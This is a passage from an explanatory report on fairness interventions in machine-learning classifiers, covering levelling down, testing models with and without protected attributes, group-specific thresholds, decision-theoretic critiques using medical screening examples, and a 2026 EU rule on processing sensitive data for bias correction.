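The researchers also applied MirrorFair, the method they considered the best available, only to the worse-off group and kept the original predictions for everyone else. The worse-off group gained as much as before, the better-off group kept its advantages, and accuracy was similar in 28 of 32 tasks. In 16 tasks, the gap in positive predictions between the groups was significantly wider than with ordinary MirrorFair, so someone who looked only at the gap would prefer the ordinary version, even though it made the better-off group worse off. The selective version also requires knowing each new applicant's group, which would rule it out for most American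 lenders.

### Levelling down in image classifiers

In the strictest form of levelling down, predictions get worse for every group. Chen and colleagues did not find this as a general pattern in their tabular income and credit data. But according to their summary, *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) found that debiasing methods made image classifiers worse for all groups, with the largest decline for the group that had been best off. It is hard to see who benefits, but because the gap between groups narrows, this is a trade-off between accuracy and fairness rather than a loss of both.

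The difference may come from how closely the models fit their training data. Image networks are often large enough to classify every training picture correctly. Such a network has no gap in error rates on its training data, so a fairness penalty can't reduce its mistakes on the worse-off group there. The penalty can still disrupt how the network classifies new pictures. The models that Chen and colleagues debiased misclassified 9% of their training data on average, and each group's rates moved in the same direction on training and test data. This fits the explanation, although they didn't test it by varying model size.

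*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives a more general reason to expect some levelling down. Most fairness measures require equal rates without specifying what the rates should be, and designers choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Suppose two groups of equal size have rates 10 points apart when each group's threshold is set for maximum accuracy, and the accuracy lost by moving a group's rate grows with the square of the distance. Closing the gap by moving one group's rate 10 points loses 100 units of accuracy, while moving both rates 5 points towards each other loses 25 + 25 = 50. The most accurate way to equalise the rates therefore makes the better-off group worse off as well as making the other group better off.

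Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in medical imaging. They write in *SWiFT* that methods that enforce fairness during training often reduce accuracy for both groups, because they have no explicit way to protect the smaller one. They blame methods that change a network's weights without distinguishing the ones that carry the bias from the ones that detect the disease.

Their own method estimates how much each weight contributes to the gap between groups and how much to the diagnosis. It then briefly retrains the network on a small, balanced set of images, making large changes to the weights that mainly contribute to the gap and small changes to those that mainly contribute to the diagnosis. In tests on four collections of skin images and two of chest X-rays, it reduced bias by sex, age or skin tone, and its diagnostic accuracy matched or exceeded that of competing methods.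 So levelling down isn't inevitable in medical images, even if it is common. The student-performance audit found a possible case outside imaging.

### Fewer cases of discrimination, but sometimes worse ones

Averages over groups can also hide what happens to individuals. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, counted a person's record as a case of discrimination if changing only protected attributes, such as race, sex or age, changed the model's prediction by more than 5 percentage points. To measure severity, they sorted the predictions for all versions of the person into up to 20 bands and counted the bands that contained at least one. A score of 19 means the same person could receive almost any prediction, depending on the protected attributes.

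The researchers debiased 18 neural networks by retraining them with cases of discrimination added to the data. Four of the networks show how much the results varied:

| Network | Accuracy | Cases found | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no. 2 | 83.2% → 82.3% | 2,245 → 1,244 | 19 → 20 |
| Bank marketing, no. 5 | 90.3% → 89.8% | 1,608 → 264 | 6 → 9 |
| Income, no. 12 | 82.2% → 81.7% | 1,662 → 1,483 | 20 → 15 |
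| Income, no. 8 | 82.5% → 81.7% | 2,072 → 3,089 | 17 → 20 |

In the first two, retraining left fewer cases but made the worst one more severe. Akash and colleagues say this often happened, but their detailed results show it in only three of the 18 networks, and in one of those the increase was trivial. Losses in both fairness and accuracy were more common. In six networks, including the last one in the table, retraining increased the number of cases and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

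All of these networks use protected attributes as inputs. A model without those inputs would automatically get a perfect score on this test, no matter how differently it treated the groups through proxies.

### Do the benchmarks exaggerate the problem?

In *Beyond Accuracy-Fairness*, Goethals, Calders and Martens (2024) object that benchmarks compare methods that select very different numbers of people. On the Adult data, where 23.9% of people have high incomes, one debiasing method predicted a high income for 0.5% of people and another did so for 39.3%. A bank with a fixed amount to lend, or a university with a fixed number of places, could use neither method.

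The comparison is also a poor measure of how well each method separates positives from negatives. If a model selects 0.5% of people and 23.9% are real positives, its accuracy must be between about 75.6% and 76.6%, even if the selection is random. Its gap in positive predictions will probably be small too, because it selects so few people. Changing the threshold could make the model much more accurate, but might also widen the gap.

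Goethals and colleagues would instead use the AUC to compare how accurately each method ranks people within each group, and decide afterwards how many to select from each. This seems right where places are limited. It would show that some of the double losses in the benchmarks come from the choice of threshold, and probably that some of the apparent successes do too. But a hospital or lender that installs a debiased model with its default threshold gets the kind of predictions that the benchmarks scored. The AUC within a group can also stay the same while the group's risk estimates become badly wrong, as happened with the breast cancer model.

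Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that improving fairness caused a negligible loss of accuracy in real problems where a public programme with limited resources must decide whom to help. The result held across several policy areas, amounts of resources, time periods and relative sizes of the protected groups. The study extended an earlier project in Los Angeles that used predictions to offer social services to people at risk of going to jail.

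This conflicts less with the benchmarks than it seems to. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the public policy study compared the share of real positives found in each group with the share of selected people who were real positives, for a fixed number of places. That avoids the problem Goethals and colleagues describe. It also matches the fairness measure to the programme's purpose, whereas the benchmarks judge every method by several measures, including some it was not designed to improve.

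The 25% rate is a poor estimate of the risk in any particular project because it averages over good and bad methods, mostly with standard settings, on a handful of public datasets. The public policy results are encouraging for programmes that resemble those studied, but they don't show whether a method from a software library will work on different data.

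## Choosing and testing a debiasing intervention

To find out what removing a protected attribute will do in a particular project, a designer has to check what the data mean, then train the model with and without the attribute and compare the results.

### What to ask before changing the model

The choice of intervention should start with the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a widely used algorithm that was meant to find patients with high medical needs but predicted the cost of their care instead, and favoured white patients over Black patients. Dropping race from such a model would still leave it predicting cost instead of need. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that developers of criminal risk scores often predict arrests for violent offences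 instead of minor ones, because police are thought to record violent crime more evenly across races.

If the label is sound, the designer can check whether each input predicts it the same way in every group, for example by letting the input's weight vary by group and testing whether the weights differ by more than chance. If they do, as with family history of colorectal cancer, removing the attribute prevents the model from correcting for the difference.

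It also matters whether a flag helps or harms the person who gets it. The 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues) examined gender-blind COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. About 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with about 65% of men with the same score. Women with a 7 were about as risky as men with a 5, so a judge who detains everyone above a certain score holds women to a stricter standard. In a screening programme, overestimating women's risk in the same way would only lead to some unnecessary tests for them.

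The answers determine which fairness measure fits the decision. The designer should choose that measure, and decide how large a difference would matter, before seeing any results. Otherwise the designer can easily find a measure on which the preferred model looks fair.

### Training the model with and without the attribute

The basic test compares two versions of the model that differ only in whether the protected attribute is an input. The designer trains both on the same records and tunes them equally, because otherwise a difference between them might only reflect better settings. The designer then compares them on records that were not used to train or tune either one, ideally from a later year or another site. For each group, the comparison should include the AUC, calibration, the error rates at the threshold the organisation will use, and the number of people whose decision changes.

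Checking only the AUC would have missed most of the harm in the breast cancer and lending cases, but checking only calibration can also mislead. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. Suppose half the applicants in one neighbourhood have a 5% risk of default and half have a 25% risk. A score of 15% for everyone there is perfectly calibrated, but a bank that rejects anyone above 10% would reject the safe applicants along with the risky ones. The AUC within that neighbourhood would be 0.5, which would reveal the problem.

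Each comparison also needs a margin of error. Both models are tested on the same patients, so the designer can calculate the margin from the cases where they disagree. Suppose 300 people in a minority group have a disease, and each model misses about 30% of them. If the aware model finds 12 patients whom the blind model misses, and the blind model finds 4 whom the aware model misses, the miss rates differ by 8 out of 300, or 2.7 percentage points. The margin is about 2.6 points either way, so the difference is just large enough to be unlikely to come from chance. If each model had been tested on a different 300 patients, the margin would have been about 7 points.

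This margin accounts only for chance in who is in the test set. To account for chance in the training data as well, the designer can draw a random sample from the training records, with repeats allowed, and retrain both models on it. Doing this several hundred times gives a range of differences between the models, and the middle 95% form a confidence interval.

The test should also cover attributes the designer wasn't trying to protect, because reducing one bias in language models sometimes worsened another. But with enough groups and combinations of groups, some differences will appear by chance. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, recommend concentrating on groups with known histories of unequal health.

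### Two results from UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues ran a test of this kind on volunteers aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large health study. One model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people with a risk above 15% to a diet and exercise programme. The data covered 477,558 people, of whom 94.3% were white, 2.1% Asian and 1.6% Black.

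The researchers wanted a score that they could compare between groups. The usual net benefit score, which Khor and colleagues used for colorectal cancer, is zero in every group if nobody gets treatment, even though that policy is hardest on the group with the most illness. They therefore added each group's starting level of health:

benefit = 1 − π + (λ / N) × (TP − FP × t / (1 − t))

Here N is the size of the group, π is the share who will develop the disease, TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and t is the threshold. With t at 15%, a false positive lowers the score by 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, of the amount a true positive raises it. λ is how well the treatment works, set here to 0.58 because an earlier prevention programme had reduced new cases by 58%. A group in which nobody develops diabetes scores 1. The table shows the scores multiplied by 10,000.

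| | Asian | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred | 9,380 | 9,572 | 9,679 | 9,801 |
| Referrals based on the model with ethnicity | 9,435 | 9,597 | 9,690 | 9,808 |

The model without ethnicity underestimated risk for Asian participants, so it scored 32 points lower for them than the model with ethnicity (95% confidence interval 16 to 49). That loss is more than half of the 55 points that the model with ethnicity had gained for them.

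Referring a random 5% of people also narrowed the gap between Asian and white participants, but only by harming both groups. A designer should therefore look at each group's score as well as the gap.

The evidence is limited because the minority groups were small, all the models made overly extreme predictions for those groups, and the researchers tested the models on resampled data from the same study instead of on patients from elsewhere.

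The second model predicted lung cancer, and the sensitive attribute was the level of deprivation where a person lived. Leaving it out made no meaningful difference to any fifth of the population, so a designer with a reason to avoid that input could drop it with almost no downside.

*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) describes another case in which poor calibration seems to do little harm. A model without race was substantially miscalibrated across racial and ethnic groups, but assuming a screening costs $100, adding race was worth only about $1.50 per person, averaged over everyone, including the many people whose screening decision would not change.

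### Separate models that share a goal

If the test shows that removal does harm, a designer who is allowed to use the attribute has several alternatives. One is to train a separate classifier for each group but choose the classifiers together, as Dwork and colleagues do.

For each group, the designer trains a series of classifiers that flag different numbers of people, and keeps the most accurate one for each number. A program then tries every combination of one classifier per group and picks the combination with the lowest joint loss, a score that counts both errors and differences between groups. With two groups and ten classifiers for each, the program compares 100 combinations, but the designer trains only 20 classifiers.

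The shortcut works because false positives and false negatives rise and fall together when the number of flags is fixed. If a classifier must flag exactly 30 people, replacing a healthy person on the list with an ill one removes one error of each kind. The most accurate classifier for a given number of flags therefore has the fewest errors of both kinds. The shortcut also requires that the joint loss never reward extra errors when the number of flags stays the same. A penalty on unequal rates of positive predictions meets this condition, but a penalty on unequal false negative rates doesn't, because a classifier can reduce it by levelling down, which here means missing more people in the better-off group.

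Dwork and colleagues also proved that, for linear classifiers and decision trees of limited size, there are populations in which the best single model has an error rate at least 25 percentage points higher than separate models for each group, even with group membership as an input. In tests on 47 public datasets, separate models often improved performance and much less often reduced it. These tests provide little evidence about real groups because the researchers had no protected attributes and used the first yes-or-no feature in each dataset instead.

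Small groups remain a problem, as the overfitting in the colorectal cancer study showed. Dwork and colleagues used transfer learning, in which each group's classifier also learns from other groups' data. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues did something similar, giving more weight to people outside the group who most resembled its members. Their separate diabetes models performed only about as well as the single model with ethnicity as an input.

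### A threshold for each group

Another option, called post-processing, leaves the training unchanged. The designer builds the most accurate model available, then sets a different threshold for each group to get the desired balance of errors.

In the earlier screening example, 400 of the 1,000 people in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B were ill. The group-aware model missed 20% of the ill people in A and 30% in B. Suppose it flags everyone with a risk above 30%, and that lower thresholds for group B would have these results:

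| Threshold for group B | Ill, flagged | Healthy, flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 140 | 140 | 30% | 17.5% |
| 20% | 150 | 170 | 25% | 21.25% |
| 10% | 160 | 230 | 20% | 28.75% |

Lowering the threshold to 10% makes the false negative rates equal. The programme then finds 20 more ill people but scans 90 more healthy ones, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 76.5%. Lowering the threshold to 20% adds 3 scans of healthy people for each extra ill person found, and lowering it from 20% to 10% adds 6.

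The false positive rate in group A is still 20%, so the programme has replaced a gap in missed cases with a gap in false alarms. To equalise both rates, it could replace some of group A's predictions with random ones until 28.75% of the healthy people in that group got scans as well. This would add about 53 unnecessary scans without finding anyone else who is ill.

A small tolerance avoids this waste. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, let the designer choose the largest acceptable gap, r. A linear program then picks a false positive rate and a true positive rate for each group from those the model's scores can achieve. It minimises total errors while ensuring that each rate differs by at most r between groups. Standard software solves it quickly. In the screening example, a threshold of 20% for group B meets a tolerance of 5 points, with 30 extra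 scans of healthy people and no random predictions.

Cruz and Hardt then tested whether more elaborate methods do better. They used five tasks from US census surveys, such as predicting income or employment, with race as the protected attribute. For each task they trained 1,000 models, 50 from each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. They repeated this with only two racial groups and added a survey of medical spending, bringing the total to 11,000 models.

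Debiasing methods are hard to compare fairly, since one may look better only because it started from a better model. To measure how good each model's underlying scores were, the researchers "unprocessed" it by choosing the group thresholds that made it most accurate, regardless of fairness. They then took the most accurate model for each task, adjusted its thresholds to reach various gaps in error rates between groups, and compared the results with all the other models on new data.

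At every size of gap, this one model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error. Methods that try to remove the protected attribute's influence before training generally did poorly. One, based on Zemel's fair representations, achieved small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. The other, which removes correlations between the attribute and the inputs, also gave poor trade-offs. Yet on two of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing was one trained on inputs from the correlation remover, so removing correlations evidently didn't always damage the scores.

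This is strong evidence for census-style tables, where existing algorithms may already be close to the best possible predictions. Cruz and Hardt didn't test images or text, where self-training and other changes to training may still be useful. Their method also requires knowing each person's group when making the decision, and they don't address whether equal error rates are worth having.

### Accurate predictions and fair actions

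Corbett-Davies and colleagues think equal error rates are often the wrong goal. As in the earlier calculation for preventive drugs, treating someone is worthwhile when their risk is above a threshold set by the benefits and drawbacks of treatment. If the treatment works equally well for everyone, this threshold is the same for every group, and race or gender matters only if it helps estimate risk.

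Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening to show how equalizing decision rates across groups can harm people in each group. Using a survey of about 15,000 American adults, they calculate that 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans are above the recommended screening threshold, a 1.5% risk of diabetes. To screen 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for White patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and some White patients would have one that wasn't worthwhile.

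Leaving race out causes the same two errors, because a nominal threshold of 1.5% then works like a threshold of 3% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes the same pattern, and *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* concludes that race-free assessment would harm patients of all races. That conclusion is right in principle if race adds information about people near the threshold, but the size of the harm remains a separate question. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that the legal, political and social benefits of leaving race out may sometimes outweigh the harm.

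The case for a single threshold is weaker when places are limited, because helping one person then means turning away another. In the lung cancer example, if only 3% of people could have scans, choosing different thresholds could raise the score of the most deprived fifth by 4.2 points per 10,000 while lowering the overall score by at most 0.8, a trade-off many people would accept.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if a college wants both strong students and a diverse class, every efficient policy ranks applicants within each group and sets a threshold for each group. They simulated a college that could admit a quarter of its million applicants, and imposed five definitions of fairness based on cause and effect, such as requiring that an applicant's chances not depend on how race had affected their test score. In each case, the college could have admitted a more diverse and better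 prepared class by ignoring the definition. Two of the definitions allowed the college to admit students only by lottery. The general theorem behind this result doesn't cover demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

### Counting what happens to patients

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to UTICalc, a calculator that doctors already use to estimate the risk that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. If the risk is at least 2%, UTICalc recommends taking urine through a catheter, which is uncomfortable. If the risk after the urine test is at least 5%, it recommends antibiotics. The 2018 version used Black race as an input, which the 2022 version replaced with the child's history of infections and the length of the fever.

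The new version significantly narrowed the gap between Black and other children in the share of infections detected. To see whether this helped the children, the researchers built a decision tree covering the catheter, the test, the antibiotics and the possible results, including a 10% chance that the infection resists treatment. They gave each result a value based on its financial cost, then averaged the values, weighted by probability.

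The average value barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap between Black and other children narrowed from 0.0151 to 0.0068, which the researchers report as not significant. They conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

The study shows that the two can differ, but it doesn't establish that outcomes stayed equally unfair. The gap more than halved, and the reported change of 0.0083, with a standard deviation of 0.0027, fits poorly with the reported p-value of 0.44. Many decisions also changed. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Of 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did. Values based on cost may also understate how much a missed infection or an unnecessary catheter matters to a family. Because the new version added two inputs, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race.

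### Unequal thresholds and biased labels

People who object to race or gender in a model can object even more strongly to group-specific thresholds. In the screening example, someone in group B with a 12% risk gets a scan, but someone in group A with a 25% risk doesn't. The person in group A could fairly call that unequal treatment. Dwork and colleagues note that some jurisdictions prohibit even using different weights for different groups in decisions such as hiring. Baumann found that constraints meant to improve fairness sometimes left some subgroups significantly worse off.

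Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that blind models also apply different standards to different groups, as the diabetes example shows. This is a good defence of using race to estimate risk and then applying one threshold to everyone. Using different thresholds for people with the same risk needs a separate justification, such as scarce places or a treatment that works better in one group.

The other main objection is that predicting a label accurately isn't a benefit if the label is biased. Group membership may then help the model reproduce the bias, as in the example of unequal hospital admissions. Group-specific thresholds don't reliably fix this, because the designer calculates the error rates from the same biased records.

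Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this objection and say there is no easy solution in criminal justice, because arrests and convictions are usually all anyone can observe. The decision-theoretic argument therefore applies only when the model predicts something that matters in itself, such as diabetes confirmed by a blood test.

### What EU law now allows

Every method in this section requires data on who belongs to which group. European data protection law generally restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not gender or age. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias.

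*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* widened this exception in July 2026. The new Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. All of these organisations may process special categories of data if this is strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. The article "does not create any obligation" for them to look for bias.

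The organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias. It must limit reuse of the data, apply strong security such as pseudonymisation, and restrict and document access. It may not pass the data to anyone else, which could make it harder to hire an outside auditor. It must also record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

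An EU lender that meets these conditions can therefore use ethnicity data to compare models with and without ethnicity, whereas a US consumer lender usually has to estimate race from names and addresses. The EU exception seems better suited to testing a model, or correcting it during training, than to using ethnicity in each decision, because the deletion rule fits poorly with a system that needs every new applicant's ethnicity to choose a threshold.
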